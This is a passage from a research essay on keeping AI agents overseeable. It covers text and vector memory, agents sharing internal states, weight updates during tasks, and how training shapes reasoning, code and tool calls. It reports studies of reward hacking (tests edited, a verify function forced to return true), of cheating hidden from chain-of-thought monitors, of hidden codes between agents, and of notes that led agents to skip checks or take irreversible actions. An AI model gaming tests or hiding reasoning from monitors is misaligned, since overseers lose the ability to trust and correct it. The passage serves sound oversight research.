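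Zhao and colleagues got less reassuring results in a much larger study, with 13 models and nine sets of tasks. They distinguished between raw records, which are step-by-step histories of earlier successes, and condensed notes, which are short lessons that a model draws from those histories. They emptied both kinds or replaced them with unrelated material. They also shuffled the steps in the raw records, and they damaged some of the words in the condensed notes or replaced the whole text with symbols.

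On most tasks, agents did much worse when the raw records were changed, but changing the condensed notes made little difference. For example, when Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered questions that draw on several Wikipedia articles, it scored 53 with intact notes and between 47 and 56 with altered ones. ReasoningBank has only condensed notes. Removing them lowered the success rate on all four groups of web tasks, but replacing them with unrelated text or symbols had hardly any effect. The agents seem to have benefited from having some text in that part of the prompt, regardless of its content, so someone who read the notes to find out why the agents had improved would have been misled.

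Many of these notes may have been too vague to matter. One is an instruction to look up the exact name when search results are ambiguous, which a capable model would probably do anyway. Average scores can also hide a note's effect, since replacing a note that helps with some tasks and harms others may leave the average unchanged. Zhao and colleagues examined web tasks that an agent completed without notes but failed with them, and found that some notes had led it to pursue the wrong goal or skip checks.

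Liang and colleagues measured specific actions instead, and found that notes had large effects. After the coding chores, they gave the agents simulated tasks with much higher stakes, such as changing a company's payments. Each agent started a new session with no memory, the transcript of the earlier session, or the note it had written. Without memory, Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 took irreversible actions without the necessary check less than 1 per cent of the time. With transcripts, they did so between 10 and 60 per cent of the time, depending on the model and type of task. With notes, the rate was 66 to 81 per cent for Sonnet and 35 to 58 per cent for Opus.

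In another experiment, agents spent ten sessions correctly updating outdated software tests. They then faced 50 cases in which the test was right and the code had a defect, such as giving an unknown user an administrator's rights. Claude Sonnet 5 changed the test to accept the defective code in 3 per cent of runs without memory, 1 per cent with transcripts and 82 per cent with its own notes. The condensed notes influenced the agent far more than the raw transcripts did, the reverse of what Zhao and colleagues found. The results probably differ because an agent can act directly on a rule to update any test that disagrees with the code, whereas a general tip about searching hardly affects its choices.

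Liang and colleagues found that ratings of how broad a note was did not consistently predict how often agents acted unsafely, and they conclude that auditing the text alone is not enough to identify dangerous notes. They designed the scenarios to bring out harmful effects and mostly tested Claude models, so the rates don't show how often notes lead agents to act unsafely in ordinary use.

Stored experience can also change an agent's behaviour in ways the text doesn't describe. *Experience Rot* (2026) found that agents with a record of using a tool successfully stopped checking whether it still worked the same way. The record could be accurate and contain no advice to stop checking. Adding version labels or pointers to the documentation didn't reliably solve the problem, but having the agent check the stored result did. The tests used small, artificial services in which one detail of the interface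 had changed.

The closest experiment to a test of editing is again *Can an LLM dream?*, which corrupted the material the agent used to rewrite its memory. When unrelated text replaced 40 per cent of the material, the agent lost 14 points overnight, and one run's memory ended up with 112 notes marking content as corrupted. When the researchers instead altered 40 per cent of the details, the agent lost 21 points, and one run's memory contained only one such note. The agent recognised obvious nonsense but mostly accepted plausible errors, which also matters if someone deliberately falsifies its records.

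None of these experiments paraphrased the notes. The closest evidence comes from *Despite Instructions* (2026), which reports on agents that had improvised a hidden code in their messages to each other. Rewording those messages cut the share the receiver could decode from 98.8 to 45 per cent. Wording can therefore carry information beyond its plain meaning, but this doesn't show that agents use such codes in their own memory files.

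A paraphrase test can also miss a hidden signal. *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (2026) explains that the rewriter must preserve a text's meaning while destroying anything hidden in it, which is impossible when the meaning itself is the signal. For example, an agent might record a supplier's price on days when it wants its later self to place an order, and the delivery time on other days. Both facts would be true, and a careful paraphrase would preserve both them and the signal. To detect it, a researcher would have to replace one true fact with another and see whether the agent's orders changed.

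Such tests would be slow to run on a whole memory file. In Cloos and colleagues' design, each edited version takes 20 hours of running time, so testing 200 entries one at a time would take 4,000 hours and still miss entries that matter only in combination. An overseer would have to be selective, perhaps starting with entries that grant a permission or tell the agent to skip a check. Since the most damaging notes may look harmless, it would also make sense to compare the agent's behavior with the whole file and with none of it.

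## Memory and messages stored as numbers

An overseer can at least read the words in an agent's text memory. If the agent saved its network's activations instead, the overseer would find only long lists of numbers. The agent could keep working from those numbers in later sessions, so its working memory would no longer be text that people can understand by default, and premise 4 would fail. Agents could also send each other numbers instead of written messages, or store what they learn as changes to their own weights.

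### From the top of the network back to the bottom

Every transformer already stores numbers while it runs. As it processes a token, each layer saves some results in a key-value cache, and the same layer looks them up when it processes later tokens. The cache adds no hidden steps, because information in it moves only to later tokens and higher layers. Anyone who has the text and the model can also recompute the cache.

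An opaque memory breaks the limit when it carries a result from a high layer back to a low one. Suppose an agent has a bank of vectors that it can search and add to. The loop could work like this:

1. The agent works on a task, and its software saves a vector from one of the network's last layers.
2. In a later run, the software fetches the vector and feeds it into the bottom layer along with the ordinary text.
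3. The network processes the vector through all its layers and combines it with any new information.
4. The software saves the result as a new vector, again from near the top.
5. Another run fetches the new vector, and the cycle repeats.

In the school pencil example, the agent could store a vector that stands for 391 pencils on Monday and another that stands for 345 on Tuesday. In a network as wide as Gemma 3 1B, each vector would be a list of 1,152 numbers.

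Each cycle adds a whole forward pass to the longest path without a readable step. By Redwood's count, a forward pass of Gemma 3 1B has a depth of 1,954. The first stored vector would have up to 1,954 hidden steps behind it, the tenth up to 19,540 and the thousandth up to about 1.95 million. If the agent had to write "391" and read it back, the count would restart from zero each time.

This is why Brown-Cohen and colleagues find no bound on opaque serial depth in terms of the number of layers, the number of tokens and the width of the network. Those quantities limit the computation within one run, but not the number of runs a stored vector has passed through. Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect that a bound based on the total number of runs, or of writes to memory, would be too high to give any assurance. For a service that runs a model like Gemma 3 1B a million times a day, such a bound would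 rise by almost two billion steps daily.

The actual depth depends on the longest chain of reads and writes. If a thousand sessions all read the first vector and each saves a new one, no new vector has more than two forward passes behind it. If each session reads the vector that the previous one saved, the last vector has about a thousand. An overseer with a log of which sessions read and wrote each entry could work out the depth without understanding the entries.

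The agent might write an ordinary chain of thought throughout, and that text could be clear and seem complete even though part of the reasoning went through the memory bank. Sheffield and colleagues still count the full depth when a model produces text alongside its internal states, because a long path runs through the states.

Opaque memory also limits the experiments overseers can do. They could delete a vector, as they could a text note, and see which behaviour disappears. But they couldn't paraphrase the vector or edit its meaning without first finding out what it meant.

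### Agents that exchange internal states

The same loop can run through several agents. One sends a vector to another, which processes it and sends the result to a third. Under Redwood's rules, the longest chain of these exchanges determines the group's depth, just as the longest chain of reads and writes does for a memory bank.

However, depth is a poorer guide here. Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) points out that agents could share parts of their key-value caches and so communicate in ways people can't read, with only a small increase in depth. If layer 10 of one agent reads what layer 10 of another has saved, information still moves only across to the same layer or up to higher ones. The exchange could be about as shallow as one forward pass, even though the second agent has received thousands of unreadable numbers for every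 token. By contrast, Sheffield and colleagues describe a looped transformer that shares a cache between layers at different heights, so its depth would grow in proportion to the number of tokens.

Depth also doesn't measure how much work is done in parallel. Suppose a thousand agents each run one forward pass on a different part of a problem and send their internal states to one more agent, which combines them in a single pass. The depth is only two passes, but the agents run 1,001 passes in total without producing anything people can read along the way. If the agents had reported in text, the largest unreadable block would have been a single pass. Sheffield and colleagues therefore suggest a second measure, the greatest amount of computation done by any set of models that interact without readable tokens.

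Sheffield and colleagues expect connecting copies of a model through their internal states to matter most for models that already reason in those states. Building such a model may take a lot of research and engineering, but connecting many copies may then be very easy. They think companies that can't avoid building such models should at least avoid connecting them this way.

Agents can stop using plain language even when they have no reason to hide anything. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes how coordinating agents can drift towards more efficient formats that people can't interpret without special tools. Readability can decline gradually, and people may not notice until an audit or investigation fails. Redwood's measure doesn't detect this drift when it happens within ordinary tokens, as shorthand or private codes.

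### Weights that change during a task

An agent can also remember something by changing its weights. In test-time training, a model makes small updates to its weights while it works on a task, for example after each part of a long document. Later forward passes use the new weights, so text the model has read can influence them even when it is no longer in its context.

Sheffield and colleagues classify this and the other ways of carrying information forward as follows:

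| What carries the information | Effect on opaque serial depth |
|---|---|
| Text notes, summaries and messages | None |
| Stored activations | Grows with the longest chain of reads and writes |
| Internal states sent between agents | Grows with the longest chain of exchanges |
| Weight updates while the model produces an answer | Grows with the updates |
| Training between tasks, including after release | None |
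| Weight changes that an agent makes through readable code | None |

Sheffield and colleagues count weight updates made during a task because of how training works. Backpropagation, the standard training method, starts from an error at the network's output and works backwards to calculate how each weight should change. This gives information a route from the last layer to the first, which a forward pass doesn't have. In principle, with some setting of the weights, an update could carry everything in the last layer back to the first, and the model could then reason through its weights without limit. Sheffield and colleagues think it is hard to rule out in advance that a particular scheme would do something like this.

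They are less concerned about the simplest version, called dynamic evaluation, in which a model keeps learning to predict the text it is processing. No training signal passes back through the weight updates, so the model isn't directly trained to store useful thoughts in them. Their current definition still counts these updates when the model is generating its own text, but they say a reasonable alternative could exclude them.

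Some newer systems remove that safeguard. TTT-E2E, from 2025, adds an outer round of training that adjusts the model so that its later updates to itself help as much as possible. Error signals pass back through many successive updates, which directly rewards the model for recording useful information in its weights. Sheffield and colleagues would count this as hidden depth under any version of their definition, but they consider it much less worrying than full latent reasoning unless the updates are very frequent.

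Training between tasks also sends information backwards through the network. If this counted towards depth, every model would have enormous depth before it answered its first question, and the measure couldn't distinguish between designs. Sheffield and colleagues therefore treat training as something a company does to a model from outside, not as part of the model's own reasoning. They apply the same standard when an agent helps change a model. For example, an agent might write code that finds a steering vector, a set of numbers that shifts a network's behaviour when added to its activations. The code breaks the hidden path because it is readable. A design that fed final-layer activations straight into such a vector would have no readable step.

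The line is clear for a chatbot that answers in a minute, but much less so for an agent that works on one project for months. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* gives the example of CodeBot, a programming assistant whose weights change whenever users accept, reject or correct its suggestions. After six months, its weights differ from those its developers evaluated. The updates add no depth if each suggestion is a separate task, but they look much more like memory if the whole software project is one task. The choice matters little for comparing two architectures, but a great deal for explaining why CodeBot made a decision in month six.

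### Fast and slow loops

A memory bank usually changes more slowly than a model's internal state during latent reasoning. Sheffield and colleagues consider slow loops somewhat less concerning and suggest an alternative definition that would exclude those taking, for example, one step per day or week. At one step a day, a memory loop would need nearly three years to complete a thousand forward passes, which a latent-reasoning model could complete while answering one question. The slow loop also leaves time for readable reasoning between steps, and for an overseer to notice that the agent's behaviour has changed.

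Sheffield and colleagues nevertheless keep slow loops in their main definition, because training a model to store and fetch information that people can't understand worries them. Speed matters most if the danger is a long plan worked out in secret. Slowness is less reassuring if the memory carries a motive, such as a preference for one supplier, since a single vector could hold that and influence every later session. Redwood Research's *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values* warns that bad values could spread between copies of a model, possibly through shared long-term memory. The post expects developers to add such memory because it is useful, for instance to an agent working in a large codebase that it built over a long period. The memory might hold text or activations.

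### How far such designs are in use

So far, memory and messages stored as numbers are mostly a forecast. *Loss of Oversight*, the UK AI Security Institute's May 2026 report by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, draws on a literature review and interviews with 25 experts from AI companies, government, non-profit organisations and universities. Taylor and colleagues note that today's systems use text both for memory and for messages to other systems. Future systems might adopt opaque memory and also keep updating their weights between sessions.

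The institute counts those between-session updates as a possible threat to oversight, although Redwood's measure leaves them out. The two positions don't really conflict, because Redwood wants to know how much a design can reason without readable steps, while the institute also considers whether people can audit a system and investigate it after an incident. An unrecorded weight update could make an incident impossible to reproduce, even if the network was shallow.

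The report covers more than twenty ways oversight could get worse and rates each for likelihood and severity. Likelihood is the chance that the problem reaches the stated severity before AI fully automates AI research and development, and "likely" means 55 to 75 per cent. Severity has four levels, from low to extremely high. A problem at the top level would substantially compromise a channel of oversight and leave no clear fallback. The summary covers only the problems with the highest ratings, and changes in memory and learning have their own heading there. The institute recommends that developers keep reasoning and memory in text where possible, and keep logs detailed enough to reproduce worrying behaviour.

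UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* reports that experts disagreed over whether models that reason in internal states will replace those that reason in text. *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, by Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, distinguishes memory features, which are already in wide use, from changes to a model's weights after release, which are still under research.

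Some current models carry unreadable state forward, but only within a single run. Kimi-K3, a Chinese open-weight model, uses DeltaNet layers, which update a hidden state from token to token. The update is simple enough that a shallow circuit can compute any later state directly from the earlier tokens, so repeating it does not give the model unlimited depth. Sheffield and colleagues find that these layers increase depth only moderately, though they still consider this somewhat concerning. They estimate that every open-weight model that reasons in text has a depth below 17,000. By their count, a model like Gemma 3 1B with an opaque memory could exceed that depth on its ninth cycle.

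Google DeepMind's DiffusionGemma repeatedly revises a draft, as other text diffusion models do, but it also passes vectors from one revision to the next. Because these vectors bypass the text, the model's depth grows with the number of revisions. With the drafts alone, the depth would be low, since every revision would start from readable tokens.

### Whether people could decode the numbers

All of this assumes that people can't read the stored numbers, but interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside networks, have some tools for reading them. One is the linear probe, a simple formula trained to detect one property from a network's activations, such as whether a request is dangerous. Taylor reports that companies are starting to use probes in some of their products. Another tool, the logit lens, shows which words an internal state would produce if the network turned it into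 output at that point. Brown-Cohen and colleagues mention it as a reason the states in latent reasoning might be interpretable.

The best evidence for this reply is a Google DeepMind study of June 2026, *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, which Sheffield and colleagues cite. It argues that researchers can often understand what DiffusionGemma's vectors encode. If the same were true of the vectors in a memory bank, an overseer could translate an entry before deciding whether the agent should use it.

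If people could reliably answer questions about the model's reasoning from decoded memories, each stored vector could count as a readable step under Brown-Cohen and colleagues' definition, and the depth they measure would fall back to about one forward pass. Under Redwood's rule, the vectors would still be opaque however good the decoder became.

Some interpretability researchers argue that overseers should monitor internal states anyway. Even a model that writes out its reasoning does a lot of unwritten computation in every forward pass. It may settle on an answer before it produces any text, or write text that doesn't reflect the real cause of its choice. A rule requiring models to put all their thinking into words could therefore never fully work. Developers also adopted the chain of thought because it improves performance, not because it helps overseers, so they might drop it if something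 else worked better. These researchers think that trying to preserve readable reasoning is useful for now, but that overseers need to prepare for its loss. They admit that today's interpretability tools may not be good enough.

The argument is persuasive up to that admission. The thyroid experiment showed that written reasoning can leave out an important influence, and a good reading of the internal states might reveal it. But needing better tools doesn't make it safe to rely on them now. Sheffield and colleagues think such methods are unlikely to fully replace the chain of thought and expect them to become less effective as models grow. Models that do much of their reasoning internally may also learn to think in less human ways, for example by following several lines of thought at once or using concepts that people don't have. A decoder that learned to put today's models' thoughts into human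 words might then fail.

Turning vectors into fluent text can also give false confidence. A natural language autoencoder has one part that describes a network's activations in words and another that tries to reconstruct the activations from the description. Sheffield and colleagues imagine a model that passes every internal state through such an autoencoder and is then trained further on results. People could read each intermediate text. But if the texts were long enough for the activations to be reconstructed almost perfectly, the system would work just like one that passed the numbers directly, and the English words might be just a code for the numbers. Accurate reconstruction shows that the text contains the information, but not that the words mean what they appear to mean.

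The test suggested earlier for text notes would be fairer. A reader sees only the decoded memory and has to say which of two slightly different sessions produced it. A decoder whose descriptions read well could still fail.

The *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommends that, other things being equal, developers prefer architectures that need a chain of thought for long serial reasoning until interpretability can provide similar insight. That qualifier leaves the hardest case open, since a company would mainly want opaque memory because it made a model better or cheaper.

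### Disclosing changes of architecture

Outsiders can't judge that trade-off if companies keep their designs secret. In September 2026, Redwood Research proposed that companies disclose enough about their architectures to show whether models could reason or communicate in internal states. The main figure disclosed would be opaque serial depth. Ideally, companies would also say whether their agents exchange internal states, whether shared memories consist of vectors, and whether agents receive parts of one another's caches. Cache sharing adds little to depth, so these answers matter at least as much as the depth figure.

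The reports would cover every general-purpose model at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier, including prototypes used only for research. A company loses less by abandoning a prototype than a finished product. Outside evaluators would verify the reports. They could do this without seeing the designs by interviewing employees, provided that employees had a way to tell them if the company's account was false.

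Redwood also wants regular evidence, perhaps every six months, of how well people can monitor these models. For example, companies would try to train a model to reason without showing it in the chain of thought, or to communicate with other models in ways that are hard to follow. Independent experts would see the unredacted results and run their own experiments. A related proposal, *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, recommends that developers publish four indicators: how natural the reasoning text is, how faithful it is, how well monitors detect problems, and how much the text helps them. Its audit of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind found that none disclosed all four.

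Test results could replace disclosure of the architecture only if the tests were reliable. A contributor to the online discussion *What is the right way to do a ban on neuralese*, where "neuralese" means reasoning in internal states, argues that relying on monitorability tests alone would lead people to overestimate safety. The contributor wants companies to make commitments about both architecture and test results, partly to give interpretability research more time. Committing to both is sensible because a new memory system could pass every test at first and become a problem only after agents had used it for months.

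Finally, Redwood asks each company to publish a policy on such architectures. The policy would cover which designs the company thinks could make monitoring harder, what evidence would show that a particular design does not, and how the company weighs performance against monitorability. The company would also disclose roughly how much it invests in these designs, for example the share of research computing and the number of researchers it assigns to them, so that outside scientists could debate the policy early.

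## How training shapes code, tool calls and notes

Training influences what an agent writes in its reasoning, code and messages, even if the architecture keeps them all in text. Developers often hide the chain of thought from graders, but they grade answers, code and tool calls, directly or by their results. So when an agent works something out in a script or a note instead of its reasoning, training puts more pressure on that text to look good.

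### Graded and ungraded text

*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, March 2025) describes an example from one of OpenAI's training runs. An agent had to repair a small code repository until its tests passed. It noted in its chain of thought that the tests checked only one function, that a real solution would be hard, and that it could "fudge" the result by making a function called `verify` always return true. Someone who saw only the edit could take it for a placeholder or a mistake, but the reasoning shows a decision to cheat.

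A developer can leave an agent's reasoning ungraded because the reasoning has no effect until the agent acts on it. Tool calls delete files, send messages and spend money, so the developer has to train the agent to make them well. Training usually shapes notes less directly. If a developer trains an agent on tasks that span several sessions, the agent learns to write notes that help later sessions succeed, whether or not a person could follow them.

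Training can't change everything about a tool call, because the call still has to work. A command that deletes a database has to identify the database. But much of a script, including its comments and variable names, doesn't affect what it does. If reviewers penalised any mention of security alerts in the program that searched for a way to attack a company's network, training could favour the name `c7` over `alerts`, and the program would find the same plan. Hiding an aim in the chain of thought is probably harder, since the model may need the words that reveal the aim in order to think.

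### When graders penalise the reasoning

Baker and colleagues also tested what happens when developers grade the chain of thought. They trained a model less capable than OpenAI's best on coding tasks, with a reward for making every test pass. They told the agent not to change the tests, but nothing prevented it from doing so. The researchers counted a run as cheating if the code passed every test but failed at least one after they restored the original tests. This check didn't depend on anything the agent wrote about its work.

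The agent soon learned to edit the tests, and it wrote openly about doing so. GPT-4o, acting as a monitor that read only the chain of thought, caught almost every cheating run by the middle of training. A second agent was then trained with a reward it received only if the tests passed and the monitor did not flag the run. It produced more genuine solutions than the first agent and cheated less, but it still cheated at a significant rate, and the monitor caught almost none of it. In a typical case, the agent considered a few possible repairs, listed some files to check, and then rewrote a test so that it would pass.

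Early in training, the penalty increased genuine solutions without increasing cheating. Problems began about a quarter of the way through. A developer could try to stop before that point, but Baker and colleagues could see it only because they had built the tasks around a cheat that software could detect. They also tried using the monitor outside training, to reject suspicious solutions from the first agent. Midway through training, that agent often failed to produce an acceptable solution in 32 attempts. These failures are inconvenient, but the developer can see from them that something is wrong.

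The cheat in this experiment took a single edit, which the monitor had no access to. More complicated cheats may be harder to carry out without reasoning about them in plain words, but Baker and colleagues expect this difficulty to shrink as models improve. They also worry about milder pressures. OpenAI's staff had used the monitor's alarms to decide which faults in the training tasks to fix, so any cheats the monitor missed could have kept earning rewards. Baker and colleagues had found no evidence of this effect.

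Google got a similar result by accident. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was also applied to the model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and not part of any production model. Features of solutions that Google associates with cheating rose by 26 per cent, while words about cheating fell by 61 per cent. The share of cheats that the model never mentioned rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. In a comparable run where the grader could not see the reasoning, words about cheating stayed about as common as before.

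These figures measure different things, and the 61 per cent fall is the easiest to misread. If the 26 per cent rise applies to the number of cheats, every 100 at the start became 126. The number the model didn't mention would have risen from about 11 to 46, while the number it mentioned would have fallen only from about 89 to 80, though it used fewer words to do so. Anyone who judged the run by its vocabulary would have thought that cheating was disappearing.

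Other companies have also graded reasoning by mistake. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes several such incidents. Redwood doesn't regard them as typical of Anthropic's safety work, since the company's risk report relied little on reading the chain of thought. Redwood wrote that OpenAI seemed to have avoided the problem, but in May 2026 OpenAI researchers published an investigation of the effects of accidental grading.

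### When graders see only the output

Keeping the chain of thought away from graders doesn't stop training from changing it. In the form of reinforcement learning that Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, used, the model makes a group of attempts at each task, and the update depends on how each attempt compares with the others:

advantage of an attempt = its reward − the group's average reward

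If two of eight attempts get a reward of 1 and the rest get 0, the average is 0.25, so each successful attempt has an advantage of 0.75 and each failure −0.25. Training then makes the tokens of the successful attempts more likely and those of the failures less likely. This includes the reasoning tokens, even if no grader read them, because the model couldn't learn to reason better otherwise.

*A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* describes two ways that training pressure on a model's output can also affect its reasoning. One arises because what a model writes in its reasoning influences what it writes next. Suppose a model mentions a shortcut in its answer 60 per cent of the time when it has openly planned the shortcut in its reasoning, and 10 per cent of the time when it takes the shortcut without openly planning it. A grader who rejects every answer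 that mentions a shortcut will accept 40 per cent of the open attempts and 90 per cent of the silent ones. Training therefore makes silent reasoning more common, even though the grader judges only the answers.

Spillover can also occur because the same weights produce a model's answers and its reasoning. A model that learns not to write about cheating in its answers may stop writing about it in its reasoning too. Drori, Marks and colleagues (2025), cited by Yan and Hewitt, warn in *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* that this can happen even when developers supervise only the output. It is still unclear whether such indirect pressure could lead a model to develop a hidden code.

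Spillover may affect agents more than chatbots, because agents can alternate between reasoning and tool calls a hundred times in one task. If graders reject calls that look suspicious, each rejection also discourages the reasoning that led to the call.

Yan and Hewitt left out penalties for suspicious text altogether and studied rewards that simply favoured the wrong thing. They trained three open models on three tasks:

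- The prompt sets a word limit, but the reward goes only to answers that exceed it.
- The model scores two responses that people liked equally, but the reward favours the one written by Google's Gemini over the one written by Anthropic's Claude.
- The model writes a program, but the reward goes only to programs that pass some of ten tests and fail others.

They also trained another copy of each model with a correct reward. On average, the models with faulty rewards cheated in 87 per cent of attempts, compared with 5 per cent for the models with correct rewards. GPT-5.6 Luna, which read the task and the chain of thought but not the output, flagged only 18 per cent of the cheating attempts. Some models reasoned about keeping to the word limit and then wrote three times that many words. In some coding runs, the reasoning shrank to phrases such as "Output code".

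Yan and Hewitt summarise the monitor's performance with a score from 0 to 1:

score = *c* × √(*h*₁ × *h*₀)

Here *c* is the share of cheats that the monitor flags, *h*₁ is the share of the faulty-reward model's honest attempts that it does not flag, and *h*₀ is the share of the comparison model's attempts that it does not flag. They adjust *c* for cheats that would have happened anyway, using the same ratio as in the thyroid experiment. One model cheated on 67 per cent of coding attempts with the faulty reward and 15 per cent with the correct one, so at least (0.67 − 0.15)/0.67, or 78 per cent, of its cheats were due to the fault. A monitor that flagged 78 per cent of the model's cheats would get the maximum *c*. The average score across all models and tasks was 0.13.

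When Yan and Hewitt removed the word limit from the prompt, the average score on that task only fell from 0.21 to 0.19, so the conflict between prompt and reward wasn't the main cause. The models mostly reasoned about what the prompt asked for and learned what the reward favoured without writing about it.

The output is a much better record of the word limit than the reasoning is, since anyone can count the words, but the overseer has to know to count them. A single preference for a Gemini response looks like an ordinary opinion. To detect the bias, someone has to compare many scores and know which company's model wrote each response.

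Yan and Hewitt also made the reasoning more informative without knowing the fault in advance. They gave another model sample attempts and their rewards, and asked it to describe what the reward favoured. They kept the description that most increased an untrained model's reward and added it to half the attempts in a new training run. They also taught the model to produce the resulting text without seeing the description. The new reasoning included sentences such as "We need to produce buggy solution", and the monitor flagged 85 per cent of the cheats, up from 18 per cent.

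The models still cheated in 79 per cent of attempts, so the method exposes a bad reward but doesn't correct the behaviour. It also made the monitor falsely flag some correctly trained models. The faulty rewards were far more consistently wrong than most real ones, so the rates are a poor guide to ordinary training. But developers can't write a perfect test for every complicated task, so some reward errors will remain even when they leave the chain of thought unchanged.

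### Process supervision of tool calls

Process supervision means grading the steps of a task as well as, or instead of, its result. Its supporters argue that a model graded only on results can reach correct answers by bad reasoning. But Baker and colleagues found that one kind of process supervision, a penalty for bad reasoning, made the reasoning less informative. They suggest that developers might supervise only part of the chain of thought. With an agent, a developer could grade the tool calls and none of the reasoning.

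Developers already do this to make agents more capable. According to *How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?* (2026), *ToolRL* found that rewarding only the final result gives an agent too little guidance in choosing tools. *TACO* (2026) adds that agents trained this way tend to call tools too often.

*ARCHER* (2026) trains small language models to use a calculator, and its reward for doing so is simple enough to work through by hand. If the reference solution needs a calculator, the reward for tool use is

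0.2 × *used* + 0.2 × *returned* + 0.6 × *consistent*

The three terms cover whether the model called the calculator, whether its calls got results, and whether the record matches what a calculator would return. In the school pencil example, a model might add the 46 pencils instead of subtracting them, call the calculator with 23 × 17 + 46 and get 437. It would seem to earn the full tool-use reward of 1 under this definition. A separate reward for the final answer would penalize the mistake, but neither reward depends on whether a reader can tell why the model added.

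Rewards for efficiency can remove useful evidence from the record. For example, if the reference solution doesn't need a calculator, a model that uses one gets a reward of 0.8 instead of 1. This saves money, but it also discourages the model from double-checking a sum with a visible call.

A well-formed tool call can still be wrong. One of the five rewards in *Synthesize and Reward* (2026) checks whether the agent completed the required steps by comparing the names of the tools and of the fields it filled in. An agent that put the wrong account number in a payment request would get full credit from this check, so a separate reward compares the values with those in a known solution. *StepTool* (2024) likewise rewards a call's success separately from its contribution to the task, because a call can succeed without helping.

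TACO measures that contribution by having the model answer before and after a tool call. The call gets credit if the answer improves and counts as misleading if it gets worse. An agent can't get this reward just by making a call look sensible. But the reward doesn't favour clarity, because a query in private shorthand gets as much credit as a plain one if it finds the same page.

| What the grader rewards | Effect on clarity | What the reward leaves untouched |
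|---|---|---|
| A call in the right format that runs | Makes calls look orderly | Whether the agent needed that call |
| A record that agrees with the tool's result | Lets a reader trust the reported values | Whether the agent asked for the right calculation |
| The same tools and values as a known solution | Favours familiar steps | Tasks with no known solution |
| A better answer after the call | None | Whether a person can follow the call |
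| A search query that a judge finds relevant | Some, if the judge needs plain wording | What else the agent could do with the results |
| A program that passes its tests | None | Names, structure and untested inputs |
| A program that a reviewer finds tidy | May improve only its appearance | Whether the names and comments are accurate |

The most useful distinction is between rewards that depend on a fact and rewards that depend on an impression. When a grader runs a program or looks up a payment record, an agent can't pass the check by choosing better words. A grader who penalises tool calls for looking suspicious relies on an impression, much as OpenAI's GPT-4o monitor did. Under that pressure, an agent might stop making the calls or learn to split them into pieces that each look innocent. Baker and colleagues penalised only the reasoning, so their experiment doesn't show which would happen.

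None of the rewards in the table depends on why the agent wanted the result. Each query in the search for the day with the fewest security staff was correct and relevant, so a process supervisor would have approved the whole plan. Supervising the agent's purpose requires reading its stated reasons, and grading those reasons brings back the original problem.

### Training code to be readable

Some of this training pressure could help overseers. A developer who rewards clear reasoning can't easily tell whether it's also accurate, because nobody has an independent record of what the model was thinking. But a developer can run a program and compare its behaviour with what a reader expected, so tests could reveal code that training had made pleasant to read but misleading. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026) recommends rewarding secondary qualities only when the code also runs correctly,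 so that a model can't earn those rewards with neat programs that don't work.

The best experimental support comes from mathematics. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024) trained a model to write solutions that a second model, the verifier, could check. Training for correct answers alone made the solutions incoherent. When the model trained with the verifier, its solutions became more accurate and stayed coherent. Contractors working under a time limit checked the final solutions about as easily as those from before training, although the model solved many more problems.

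Such training can reduce accuracy, a loss that researchers call a legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) avoids this loss by leaving the original solver unchanged and training a translator to rewrite its solutions in a form the verifier can check. Accuracy didn't fall, but tests with human readers were left for future work.

The same approach should suit code, because a developer can test whether the original and rewritten programs behave alike. The drawback for oversight is that even when the translator produces a clear, equivalent program, it has no access to the solver's reasons for writing the original, so any explanation it adds may be invented.

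Training on human judgements can also make code harder to follow. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) examined a model's programs before and after such training. The evaluators wanted correct programs, but they could reward only those that seemed correct to them. Before training, an incorrect program usually failed an evaluator's first test. Afterwards, incorrect programs could pass all three to five of the evaluator's tests, which the model had never seen in training. They also had fewer helper functions and more tangled control flow, which made their errors harder to spot.

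That experiment didn't reward readability itself. Rewarding it requires a measure, and models can exploit the usual measures. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026) reviewed 628 studies of ways to improve the quality of model-written code. When a technique relied on a single automatic score, models often raised the score without improving the code. Some revisions satisfied a static analyser, which looks for faults without running the code, but not human reviewers. Some models trained by reinforcement learning wrote trivial programs. Only 70 of the studies measured any quality besides the one they aimed to improve.

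Kadam also tested some of the techniques on current models. Repeated revision with feedback from an analyser reduced the number of issues the analyser found, but a separate model rated the revised code lower in every case. The method also reduced correctness by up to 9.94 percentage points on one set of programming problems. More capable models generally wrote code that was easier to maintain. Kadam found no well-documented study that rewarded readability during reinforcement learning and then measured it independently.

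*Towards the Readability of LLM-Generated Codes through Multitask Representation Engineering* (2026) instead adjusts a model's internal activations to make its code more readable. The code became more readable but sometimes less correct, and the researchers could balance the two by changing the strength of the adjustment.

A better reward for readability might test understanding by asking a reader to predict, from the code, what the program does with new inputs. The grader would then run the program and compare the results with the predictions. Misleading names would lower the score because they would lead to wrong predictions. A tidy script that loads ten thousand unexplained weights would also score poorly, though an analyser might rate it highly. If the reader were another model, developers would have to check regularly that people could make the same predictions, since the two models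 might come to share a shorthand that people don't understand.

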